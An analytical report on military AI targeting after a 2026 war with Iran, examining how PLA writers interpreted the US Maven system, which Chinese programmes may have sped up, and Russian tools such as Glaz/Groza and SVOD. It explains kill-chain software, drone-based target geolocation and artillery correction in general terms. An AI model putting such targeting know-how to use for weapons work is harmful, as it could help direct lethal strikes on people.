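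Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote about Maven itself. They credited AI with a role throughout the kill web, including combining intelligence, ranking targets, planning routes, conducting autonomous attacks and teaming crewed with uncrewed aircraft. Part of this matches American descriptions, but autonomous attack does not, since Maven is a decision-support system. They may have merged Maven with other American projects or described the system they expect it to become. In either case, a Chinese engineer working from their account would be trying to match a system more capable than the documented one.

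PLA writers also worried about how officers would behave around such software. In *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) found that PLA attention to AI rose markedly in the first month of the war, and that writers repeatedly called for keeping people in control. Some articles warned of a "Tacitus trap", a term named after the Roman historian that Chinese political writers use when a government has lost so much trust that people disbelieve it even when it tells the truth. The articles' concern was that if an AI system makes repeated errors, or nobody can understand it, people will lose confidence in its advice and commanders who rely on it will lose authority. For example, staff may ignore a program's correct report of a missile launcher if the previous three turned out to be lorries.

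Other PLA articles warned of the opposite error, relying too much on the system, which officials also described in the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab. The remedy for both errors is to test the system often enough that its users know when to trust it. This is difficult for the PLA because it has had no recent combat in which to check the system's answers.

### The articles of October and November

PLA Daily was still publishing enthusiastic articles about military AI in the autumn. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), published on 24 October, on the direction of military intelligentization, opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology, once armies use it, forces them to fight differently, often against their commanders' will. *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), published on 3 November, began with the claim that AI was rapidly entering military affairs and changing how wars are won. The most urgent was Zhang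 Xicheng's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Racing to the front on the intelligentization track") (2026), published on 25 November. Zhang compared preparation for intelligentized war to a quiz question that the PLA must answer, and answer before its rivals press the buzzer. He thought that a force that fell even slightly behind would find it very hard to catch up.

On 12 October the newspaper published an article about Maven itself by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, which China Military Online carried as *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"). They took the Pentagon's March decision to make Maven a permanent programme as a sign that it had moved beyond technical demonstration. In Iran, they wrote, the system rapidly screened more than a thousand key targets, coordinated weapons from different services, cut the kill chain to minutes, and then automatically assessed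 the damage and planned follow-up strikes. They also said it had precisely identified targets among civilians during the raid in Venezuela.

Their account goes further than the evidence supports. Almost nothing is public about the software's role in Venezuela, and the article doesn't mention that the first strikes on Iran used a prepared target list. A kill chain lasting minutes is also less new than it sounds. A PLA Daily article of May 2021 estimated that the time from observing an enemy to acting had shrunk from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. The two articles may be measuring different things, but if American forces could already act within 10 minutes in 2003, the gain in Iran must be in how many targets a small staff can handle at that speed.

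Zhang and Li then listed Maven's weaknesses. Its accuracy drops noticeably under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage or decoys. Keeping secret data in one place creates a security risk. In intense fighting, the system can produce more information than a commander can absorb, which slows decisions. Allies' data laws also make it harder to share intelligence across borders. The list is useful and more specific than the general warnings about overreliance in the spring. However, it omits outdated records, and the article does not mention the school, although Bloomberg had reported on the Minab inquiry only a month earlier.

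The same day's paper carried a broader survey, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI reshapes the command support system of modern war", China Military Online), by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defence University's joint operations college. Like the April commentary, they described AI as having moved from an auxiliary tool to the core engine of command support. They covered Iran only briefly, gave more space to Ukraine, and also discussed Gaza, NATO, France, Germany, Britain and Japan. They cautioned that when algorithms judge the results of strikes, their speed also magnifies the consequences of a misjudgment, and they wanted human review and a traceable line of responsibility to develop alongside the software.

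*军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), published in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, starts from the argument that a technical advantage does not turn into fighting power by itself. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through new organisations, tactics and command arrangements, and on this view AI will do the same. Zhang Xicheng, despite his urgency, spent much of his November article on the same problem. He complained that some units had received new equipment but still planned by old habits, and that smart weapons without shared data, connected units and trained people were only scattered technological ornaments.

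The newspaper also printed articles on how to close this gap. For *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战*, Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) visited a Rocket Force brigade that had used AI to upgrade its simulated battles, with a computer-controlled opponent and scores based on data instead of instructors' impressions. In *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, Li Shuwu (2026) proposed using AI to break military theory into modules that units could combine and test. He treats putting theory into use as work still to be done. On 3 December, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) argued that no algorithm can replace a commander's understanding of complex situations, moral judgment and final responsibility.

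The overall tone changed little between April and November, when Chinese military writers still combined excitement about AI with insistence on human control. The emphasis may have moved from whether AI works in war to what the PLA must do to make it work: join up data, retrain commanders, rewrite rules and test units against a serious opponent. This shift is a tentative finding, because a sample of ten articles could show almost any tone. By War on the Rocks' count, PLA Daily printed 2,513 articles in 2025 that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems, or about seven a day.

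### Did Iran change Chinese thinking or confirm it?

Graham argues that the Iran war mostly reinforced ideas the PLA already held. If the war had changed Chinese thinking, articles published after February 2026 should contain new concepts or priorities, or drop some that had been popular. But their main claims were already in print years earlier, often in nearly the same form.

A PLA Daily article of March 2021 divided precision strikes into finding, tracking, hitting and assessing a target, and predicted that AI would improve intelligence, command and firepower throughout this process. The April 2026 commentary described the same process as the "whole cycle". In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a study from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, Iida (2020) found that PLA writers already expected commanders and AI to make decisions jointly, and hoped that this would give China an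 advantage in future wars. Before the Iran war, studies at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering described a system much like Maven that combined drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and public reports to propose strikes.

The warnings also date back to at least May 2020, when PLA Daily wrote that AI remained fragile when fed poisoned data, that human supervision could weaken or disappear, and that no great power would dare to fall behind its rivals, which could lock them all into an arms race. War on the Rocks found that the number of PLA Daily articles explicitly reserving final authority over AI-enabled operations for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. The counts depend on keywords, so they measure only how often the newspaper uses certain language, but they show that both enthusiasm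 and caution were rising before the first American strike on Iran.

*Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) makes the best case that the war could still change doctrine. Kumar points out that American wars in the Gulf have done this before. Beijing learned from the 1991 war that its copies of Soviet weapons were obsolete, and the 2003 Iraq war pushed the PLA towards joint operations and, eventually, the new regional commands of 2015 and 2016. He thinks the PLA is studying the Iran war in the same way and will adjust its forces in response.

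The precedent is real, but it fits 2026 less well, because Chinese officers then saw an American version of something they had been describing for years, whereas in 1991 they saw a kind of war for which their equipment and plans were unsuited. Kumar's examples also show how long a change can take. More than a decade passed between the invasion of Iraq and the new commands, so the absence of a new doctrine nine months after the first strikes proves very little either way.

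The published articles are also a poor test of what PLA officers think, because officers write within an official framework that names intelligentization as the future of war. An editor at PLA Daily is unlikely to print the conclusion that the framework is wrong, so the newspaper would report that Iran confirmed the PLA's views even if some officers had changed their minds. Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan had already asked in early 2025 whether Chinese faith in AI went beyond the evidence, in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025). Writers with such faith can find support in almost any campaign. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, similarly judged that the PLA probably treats the war in Ukraine as a passing phase on the way to intelligentized warfare, and that the PLA may reform less if it believes it was right all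 along.

The evidence so far suggests that the Iran war confirmed what Chinese military writers already thought and probably added urgency. Both the rise in AI articles that Morris and colleagues noticed in March and the April call for faster integration point to this urgency, though an upward trend that began before the war accounts for part of this. Graham expects the confirmation to strengthen the case for continued investment in faster and more resilient combat systems, since officers can now support funding requests with evidence from a war as well as theory.

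China also has a domestic political reason to be interested in AI. By August 2026, investigations and dismissals had left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled, and the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, who oversees operational planning, was vacant. War on the Rocks argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI can make up for some of their shortcomings. If so, he had a motive to use AI in command before the Iran war began. He has also been removing officers who would have to turn the war's lessons into doctrine.

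## China's programmes and whether they have sped up

To show that the Iran war accelerated Chinese AI targeting, one would have to compare the same programme before and after 28 February 2026 and find a difference, such as more funding, higher priority, a larger order, an earlier deadline, or delivery to units sooner than planned. An announcement is not enough, because the work behind it may have begun years earlier. Even if a programme did speed up, the cause could be something else, such as the release of a better commercial AI model.

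### What the PLA was already building

Intelligentized warfare had been an official Chinese aim for more than six years when the war began. Kania (2021) described Chinese strategists developing theories of it and experimenting with new concepts, and suggested that AI wargames could help them work out how people and machines should coordinate.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the best public record of what the PLA tried to buy in 2023 and 2024. The researchers collected notices from those years in which the PLA invited Chinese companies to bid for work, then used keyword searches and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 related to AI. The model also translated each notice and extracted the project details, and the researchers checked a large subset against the Chinese. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad, covering data labelling, virtual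 reality and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

Most of the requests for help with targeting concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets. The PLA Navy needs to follow ships across large areas of ocean, and several notices were for software to combine data from different sensors for that purpose. Others were for AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, improve torpedo homing, or help missiles tell a target from surrounding clutter. A few concerned damage assessment, including a way to measure structural damage from panoramic drone images. On the command side, one notice was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles, and another was for software to match intelligence from several sources by the location of the target, much as Maven combines feeds on one map.

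Many budgets were small, and many notices gave the contractor only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was prototyping, trying many inexpensive ideas and expecting some to fail. They do not know which projects produced anything that worked, and their data exclude classified purchases. They did not count requests by technique or task because many notices were too vague to sort.

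The study also cannot show whether procurement sped up, because it treats 2023 and 2024 as a single period. A comparable count for 2026 could show whether the PLA began asking for more after the Iran war, but none has appeared. One might be hard to produce, because the notices in the study are no longer online and NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* reported in June 2025 that China had spent two years tightening control over information about what its military and intelligence agencies obtain. The short deadlines mean that a project ordered in March 2026 could have delivered a prototype by the autumn, so a quick response to the war was possible, though outsiders would probably not have seen it.

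Procurement records show one clear change of pace before the Iran war. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model to rival ChatGPT's at the end of December 2024. By the end of February 2025, military procurement records showed contractors quickly adopting it, according to NZ Herald's summary of research by the security firm Recorded Future. China's military and intelligence agencies appeared to be switching to it from Western and open-source models. The cause was a commercial release, and there is no similar evidence, with a date, a product and buyers, that the Iran war sped up China's programmes.

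At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited a complete system, called the Intelligent Precision Strike System. According to Defense One, it automated nearly everything except the order to fire. The exhibit shows that a Chinese company had thought through most of an automated kill chain 15 months before the strikes on Iran, but not that any Chinese unit uses the system. Defense One also reported on "Aiwu LLM+", a system from a People's Armed Police university that puts a language model into command software to answer questions and help plan tasks. Palantir had announced a similar use of Claude only a few months before that report.

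*面向空中战斗管理的协同任务进程管理方法* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), submitted in November 2024, describes software meant to stop plans for large air operations from collapsing once fighting starts. The same problem comes up in the air force system described below. The software divides an operation into tasks for each formation, arranges the tasks on a timeline, looks for conflicts in plans that people have drawn up, and adjusts the timing when something goes wrong. In a wargame, the researchers compared an undisturbed operation with three disrupted ones: one left uncorrected, one that the software corrected, and one with more disruption than it could correct. The software kept the operation on schedule up to that limit.

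### The systems that came to light in 2026

On 16 March, PLA Daily described an "aerial refuelling area management system" that air force technicians had built. Tankers used to circle in assigned airspace while fighters chose the nearest one, so some tankers had queues while others sat idle. The software tracks the fuel in every aircraft and the space available, pairs fighters with tankers, and sends recommendations to the pilots. It could help more aircraft reach their targets, but it does not choose those targets.

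Liu noted in *China's PLA reveals AI-assisted aerial refuelling tech* that the announcement came days after an American tanker crashed during the Iran campaign. But according to Malay Mail, the air force first tried the system in training late in 2025, so the war cannot have prompted its development. The crash may have affected when PLA Daily wrote about the system.

**A staff assistant for battalions (March).** This system got the most attention, mainly because it reportedly let a command team act 43 percent faster in a simulation. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports on a paper by Bo Huang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, published on 12 March in *Command Control and Simulation*. Their program uses language models to read incoming battlefield reports, pick out the most serious dangers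 and flag missing information for the commander. The researchers tested it in a simulated landing on a defended beach, against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. It also reportedly recalled important data with over 90 percent accuracy while jamming disrupted communications.

The coverage disagrees about what the 43 percent compares. CW Pakistan writes that the command team was faster than before, which would make this a test of people with and without the tool. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders, which compares the AI with people. It is also unclear whether decision time fell by 43 percent or speed rose by 43 percent. A decision that used to take 100 minutes would take 57 minutes in the first case and about 70 minutes in the second.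 Neither account reports whether the faster decisions were better, and the test was very small, with five experts in one simulated landing.

Reports also conflict on whether anyone uses the program. CW Pakistan calls it deployed, and *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, a 1001rss repost of the opening of a press report, says "reportedly deployed". The Defense Post says the Chinese are testing it. In more detail, CW Pakistan describes a program built into a command platform that can support a battalion, which does not show that a battalion has used it on operations.

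In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported, based on a paper in the same journal, that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of those models, fell 11.5 percent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) checked the paper and found no military AI and no such experiment. This error is a good reason to treat the battalion assistant as a simulation result until a unit demonstrates it, though it does not make the 2026 study false. The 2026 study is also peer-reviewed and came out 12 days after the first strikes on Iran, so it must describe work done before them.

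**Satellite analysis (May).** Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, reported on the Air Target Agent System, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had presented in April. The system uses a language model to select and run ordinary image-analysis programs. For example, an analyst might ask which ships have left a port since last week. The language model would divide the question into steps, run a ship detector on the old and new images, compare the results and write the answer.

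In a port-monitoring experiment, the system's target-recognition program failed because other work was using the graphics processors it needed. The system diagnosed the fault and switched to a different program without help, according to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). It acted autonomously in choosing software, and nothing in the published account connects it to a weapon. Wang Lei, one of the researchers, listed larger, real applications as future work. The Star compared the project with American use of AI in Iran, but the comparison is the newspaper's own and is little evidence of why the researchers built the system.

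**Strike planning (August).** On 2 August the state broadcaster CCTV showed an air force system that looks much closer to service. In a large air operation, commanders may have to choose from hundreds of targets, coordinate dozens of formations, divide up the weapons and time several waves of attack. Global Times' *Official documentary reveals PLA Air Force intelligent strike-planning system* reports that a team under Deng Jianping at an air force base developed software to do these calculations. Maven also handles this part of the kill chain, matching weapons to targets and proposing a plan.

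According to CCTV, the system passed a final live-fire test in which missiles and bombs hit their assigned targets. More than 100 tactical units then used its plans to carry out synchronised strikes in a large exercise, and the air force has since used it in "multiple Air Force missions". This is the strongest evidence that any of the four systems is in service. However, the live-fire test is limited evidence of the quality of the planning, because an accurate bomb will hit its assigned target whether a person or a program wrote the plan. A better test would compare the system's speed and results with those of an ordinary staff given the same targets and aircraft, but CCTV reported no such comparison. It also did not say when work began, how many bases have the system, or whether the "missions" went beyond training.

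The programme also showed an early-warning aircraft directing an attack on a command post despite decoys and jamming. Global Times writes that the aircraft identified the enemy's intentions, but does not say that AI did this. PLA Daily had named the task in April as one for AI. Official films like this deserve some caution. Jamestown Foundation's *New Documentary Promotes PLA Development* found useful information about equipment and priorities in *Gongjian*, another recent series, but no precise performance figures.

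### Xi's instruction of 30 July

Three days before the broadcast, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to strengthen the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) adds that he called for developing the "network information system", the shared network that connects sensors, headquarters and weapons, further so that the PLA could gradually establish an "intelligent military system". He also asked for rigorous tests under combat conditions. Some foreign reports said he mentioned AI in planning or command, but Xinhua's English account does not include this or any mention of Iran.

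Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) pointed out that the strike-planning system appeared just after this instruction. The timing shows only when the system was publicised. The air force could not have built the software, tested it with live weapons and used it in a large exercise within three days, and the documentary was part of the coverage around Army Day on 1 August.

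The public version of Xi's instruction is not strong evidence of acceleration, because it names no sum of money, no units and no new deadline. It repeats goals that the Party set in 2020 for 2027, the centenary of the PLA. Much of its language about AI also predates the Iran war. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee published recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which already called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces and of means to counter them. This is a sign that the priority was rising, but it came four months before the first strikes. Xi may have given more specific orders in private, or he may have wanted to remind officers of a plan that was behind schedule, and the readout doesn't show which.

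Exercises around the same time suggest that the PLA is fitting new equipment into its existing structure and tactics. In footage from 31 July and 1 August, four-legged robots with rifles and grenade launchers cleared a beach ahead of infantry and armour, and soldiers flew small attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War's (ISW) *China-Taiwan Update, August 7, 2026* (2026) judges that the robots and drones probably belonged to squads or platoons within existing companies. The tanks still advanced in dense groups, a formation that has led to prohibitive losses from drones in Ukraine. The PLA had also tested ground robots in a beach assault in January, before the war on Iran. ISW concludes that the PLA remains hesitant to make major changes to its doctrine or structure for unmanned warfare.

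### Borrowed models and scarce chips

Chinese military researchers are benefiting from American AI without running it on their own secret data. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters on more than 80 academic papers and patents, many of which the Jamestown Foundation had collected. They show wide use of distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. For example, a researcher who wants a small model that can explain what a piece of software does could send thousands of code samples to a large model, then train the small model to produce similar explanations. The small model runs on local machines and needs far less computing power.

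Researchers in Unit 96941, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, did something close to this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though not for AI targeting. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the full Reuters report, they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely within military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media, which is not AI targeting either.

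Two of the papers deal with targets. In 2024 the National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting after losing its radio link. In a study published early in 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a small target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Both used distillation, but NDTV does not say that either used training material from an American model, and it would be wrong to count them as copies of American targeting software.

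The practice is at least two years old. Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* described ChatBIT, which researchers from institutions including the Academy of Military Science had built on an early version of Meta's freely available Llama model. They trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, and a Meta vice president questioned how much it could achieve with so few. Distilled models are also limited, because they pick up only selected abilities from the larger model and remain less capable overall. They may be good enough for a narrow job such as recognising ships, but a commander who wants advice about an unfamiliar situation would notice their limits.

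Distillation is attractive partly because powerful chips are hard for China to get. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since 2022, and the PLA has kept looking for them. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In an October 2025 review summarised by The Decoder, Reuters counted 35 patent filings by Chinese military institutions that mention Nvidia hardware, including the restricted A100. In July 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in a case about servers smuggled to China, according to Taiwanese press reports cited by ISW. Nvidia is not accused of wrongdoing.

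These cases suggest that the controls slow the PLA down without stopping it. They probably hinder it most in training large models and running them for many users at once, and least in putting a compact program on a drone. Chinese researchers have reported some impressive results with the models they have, but these are hard to interpret. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a traditional planning team. This comparison measures only speed, not the quality of the analysis.

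### Obstacles inside the PLA

FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that the PLA uses wargames and predictive software to make up for its lack of recent combat experience, and that this creates new risks.

For example, if a wargame's designers assume that Taiwanese missile launchers stay in place for half an hour after firing, a program trained on it will learn that it has half an hour to hit them. Real crews may leave in five minutes. More simulated battles will not correct the mistake, because each one repeats the assumption. The PLA has had a computer wargaming system called War Skull for years, with a second generation since 2020, but Defense One notes that its value for real combat remains uncertain.

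Russia may be able to help China a little. In July The Economist reported, citing people familiar with European intelligence, that PLA soldiers had trained in drone warfare and urban combat at a complex near Volgograd used by a Russian army with long experience in Ukraine. In its *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026), ISW thinks the PLA will want more than this. Russia has settled into a war of fixed positions and failed to control the Black Sea, while an invasion of Taiwan would require China to control the strait and move quickly once ashore. Training can also teach tactics without providing the labelled images and sensor data that a targeting program needs.

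The purges affect the people who would have to approve and run such systems. Since 2023, investigations have reached most of the PLA's senior leadership. They probably began with corruption in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (2026) lists three former commanders of the force as under investigation, and the officer who took over in 2023 lost his post and his Party membership in 2025. Public appeals for reports of corruption in the Cyberspace Force were issued in August 2024, four months after it was created, and similar appeals for the air force followed in December 2025.

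The damage to research depends on how widely the investigations spread. Morris and colleagues argue that narrow ones could improve coordination between institutions without delaying progress. Broad or prolonged crackdowns could break up the small groups of experts and the stable leadership that defence research needs. Systems integration would suffer most, because it requires keeping several services and contractors working to the same design for years. Stand-alone programs, such as a tanker scheduler built by one group of technicians, are much less exposed.

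Attitudes to command are a less visible obstacle. Probasco and colleagues also attribute the PLA's interest in decision-support systems to distrust of officers, yet the model that PLA Daily prefers, "humans plan and AI executes" in DT Next's account, leaves the final decision with those officers. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because officers whose judgment is in doubt would have to catch the errors of a program meant to compensate for it.

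An academic named Yi raises a related problem in C4ISRNET's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). Fast AI-assisted operations require junior commanders to act on what the software shows them, but the PLA's command culture is highly centralised. If a battalion's software finds a target in ten seconds and the battalion then waits an hour for permission, most of the benefit is lost. The PLA could instead use the software to speed up decisions at higher headquarters, which would suit its habits better but make those headquarters and their communications attractive targets.

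PLA writers know about many of these difficulties. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. The articles focused mainly on connecting the parts of the kill chain, sharing data across services and getting several AI programs to work together. Many PLA decision-makers were starting to accept that this would be hard and might give an enemy new weaknesses to attack. Progress has differed between command and unmanned systems, so one is a poor guide to the other. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* described AI-enabled command as a distant prospect, but AI in unmanned systems as already observable. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told C4ISRNET that China may have overtaken the United States in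 AI for drone swarms.

### Have the programmes sped up?

| Programme | Public status in 2026 | Evidence that the Iran war sped it up |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker scheduling | In training use since late 2025 | None; it predates the war |
| Battalion staff assistant | Simulation; reports of deployment are doubtful | None; the research predates the war |
| Satellite-analysis agent | Research prototype | None; start date unpublished |
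| Air force strike planning | Large exercise and, according to CCTV, "missions" | Possible but unproven; start date unpublished |
| Norinco's strike system | Exhibited in 2024; PLA use unconfirmed | None |
| Language models in military software | Wide experimentation | None; procurement sped up in early 2025 |
| Robots and drones in landing forces | Exercises | Weak; the PLA tested ground robots in January |

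No programme in the table meets the test for having sped up because of the war. The strongest candidate is strike planning, because the air force could have given it more money or sent it to more bases after watching the American campaign. Proving this would require the original schedule or a record of which bases had the system before March. The air force is just as likely to have finished a long project on time and shown it off in the week of Army Day.

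The wider Chinese effort seems to have sped up, but mostly before 2026. Contractors turned to DeepSeek within two months of its release, and the Party called for faster work on intelligent forces in October 2025. The Iran war may have sped the effort up further, most plausibly through small software contracts, which the PLA can issue and complete within half a year. The public evidence does not show that it had this effect, and China did not begin building AI targeting systems because of the war.

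## Russian command and air-defence software

China is studying Western AI targeting from a distance, while Russian forces in Ukraine are adapting under attack. An army in that position first tries to counter whatever is killing its soldiers, and it soon learns whether a remedy works. But it is harder to tell what Russian forces are reacting to, because they face Ukrainian drones, Ukrainian software and American software at once. A defence against the drones is not necessarily a response to American AI.

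### Palantir's role in Ukraine

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and the company keeps a small team there to adapt its software to front-line needs. The Insider's *General AI*, an account of Ukrainian military AI, cites a Time report from early 2024 that the Ukrainian military had begun using Palantir's technology to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Ukrainian forces use Palantir's MetaConstellation for reconnaissance and targeting. It draws on many satellites to quickly get a recent picture of a chosen area.

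Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Palantir's systems also help analyse and plan long-range strikes deep inside Russia. This is the firmest public statement about those strikes. Since March 2026, Ukraine has regularly reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front.

Nobody has confirmed which Palantir product does this work. Fedorov has not named it, but the usual guess is Gotham, the company's platform for armed forces and intelligence agencies. A promotional video for Gotham briefly shows a Ukrainian battlefield, though the scene may be only an illustration.

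In May 2026, a CNN report showed maps labelled PRISMA in the background of several shots. Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses PRISMA to plan long-range drone raids. It uses data from earlier raids, such as where Russian defences shot down drones and which areas their radars covered, to calculate routes through gaps in the defences. According to The Insider, the suggestion that PRISMA runs on top of Palantir's Gotham software comes from a pro-war Russian Telegram channel. Palantir may help choose the routes, but the public evidence doesn't show that it does.

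Much of the targeting nearer the front runs on Delta, a Ukrainian system in development since 2016. Karp says Palantir supported part of the work, but Ukrainian engineers and soldiers did most of it. Delta puts both sides' positions on a shared map, uses AI to analyse drone video, and distributes targets among neighbouring units. Ukraina.ru's *Две модели против России* (2026), a Russian state-media article, says it has more than 200,000 military users.

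The same article describes two newer programs built by NATO engineers and Ukrainian military analysts, who presented them in October 2026. "Model 13" uses past raids, weather and the situation at the front to forecast where and when Russian drones will attack. "Model 32" compiles and ranks plans for artillery fire. A Russian artillery crew under fire therefore cannot tell whether American, Ukrainian or NATO software helped to find it, or whether a soldier spotted it on a screen.

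### How Glaz/Groza turns drone video into firing data

At the start of the war, Russian units marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, and a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among Russian troops in early 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, describes the replacements that volunteers and civilian engineers built. The most important is Glaz/Groza ("Eye/Thunderstorm"), whose developer is unknown.

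A strike begins with a drone operator who has the Glaz app on the drone's remote controller. When the operator sees a target, such as a howitzer, they put the crosshair on it and click once. Glaz then calculates the target's coordinates from the drone's telemetry (its flight data). In principle, the drone's position, height and camera direction are enough to locate a point on the ground.

Small errors in the camera angle matter, however. If a drone is 300 metres up and its camera points 20 degrees below the horizontal, the target is about 824 metres away across flat ground. If the true angle is 19 degrees, the target is 47 metres further away.

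Glaz sends the coordinates to a second team member's tablet, which runs Groza and shows the target on a digital map. Groza uses stored firing tables for Russian guns and mortars to calculate the range, the elevation of the barrel and how far to turn it left or right. A fire direction officer passes these numbers to the gun crew. After the first round lands, the drone operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza calculates a correction from the difference between that point and the target. The correction makes up for much of the error in the first measurement, because the same drone measured both points and is likely to be wrong about both in the same way.

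CSIS credits this process with cutting the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The older method relied on working out positions by hand and reporting them by voice, so a large reduction is plausible. The figure is a general estimate rather than an average of timed missions. An observer in direct radio contact with a battery could already have a shell fired in much less than an hour, so "hours" probably describes slow cases in which a request passed through several headquarters.

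None of these steps requires AI, since a person finds the target and the software does geometry and looks up values in tables. Glaz/Groza is therefore not AI targeting in the strict sense, though it speeds up the same kill chain. It matters because drones now carry out a large share of fire missions, up to 80 percent according to a deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, who also said that Russian forces hit roughly 300 targets a day. The American average in Iran was about 340, but a Russian target may be a single vehicle or a fortified position, so the two figures are a poor basis for comparing the forces' software.

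By August 2025, drone units and artillery batteries were routinely using Glaz/Groza. A military academy teaches it, and one drone school includes it in a ten-day course. A newer module lets units reserve radio frequencies and plan flights, because Russian drone teams had been competing for the same channels and Russian jammers had been disrupting Russian drones. CSIS concludes that Russia is often slower than Ukraine to invent such tools but spreads them quickly once they work.

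### SVOD

The Russian defence ministry began trying to build an automated command system in the early 2000s. A tactical version appeared in a large exercise in 2016 and went into production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it was vulnerable to jamming. CSIS blames institutions more than technology. State research institutes that were good at designing missiles were also developing software, and still gathered users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires. By early 2025, Russian military scholars were openly saying that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in drone-management software.

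In August 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced SVOD, a system for sharing information across the battlefield. The fullest official account is Kommersant's *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026) ("AI has already become a factor of military superiority"), an interview with Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin published on 24 November. He described SVOD as a family of digital services around a data bus, a shared channel through which separate systems exchange information.

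SVOD can take in data from radars and devices that detect radio signals. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, also lists satellite data, aerial photographs and intelligence reports as sources. SVOD puts the information on a map, and units in the same sector can pass targets to one another. The commander then decides what to fire.

Weapons with automated fire control can also connect to the bus. If enough of them did, SVOD could become the basis of a kill web. For now, Shcherbinin said, SVOD mainly collects and displays what the sensors detect. He insisted that it is not an automated command system, because such a system would have to guarantee the delivery of legally binding orders and confirm their receipt.

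As far as outsiders can tell, AI plays a modest part. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short paper from a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, finds that SVOD mostly automates data filtering and target ranking, which is still the kind of decision support Maven provides. But the one large language model that Shcherbinin described does office work. More than 2,000 people in the central military administration use it with official documents and legal databases. CSIS rates Russian military AI as fairly mature at recognising images and signals, but still experimental at handling text.

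The ministry first tried SVOD in the autumn of 2025 with "Centre", one of six large groupings of Russian forces in the war. In December, Belousov ordered its introduction in all six by September 2026. Shcherbinin says the ministry carried out the order, on the grounds that all six were using SVOD's services "to some extent" in September. A grouping could meet that standard with a few connected headquarters. He gave no number of users to compare with Delta's 200,000, and said that SVOD still had to be expanded and people trained to use it.

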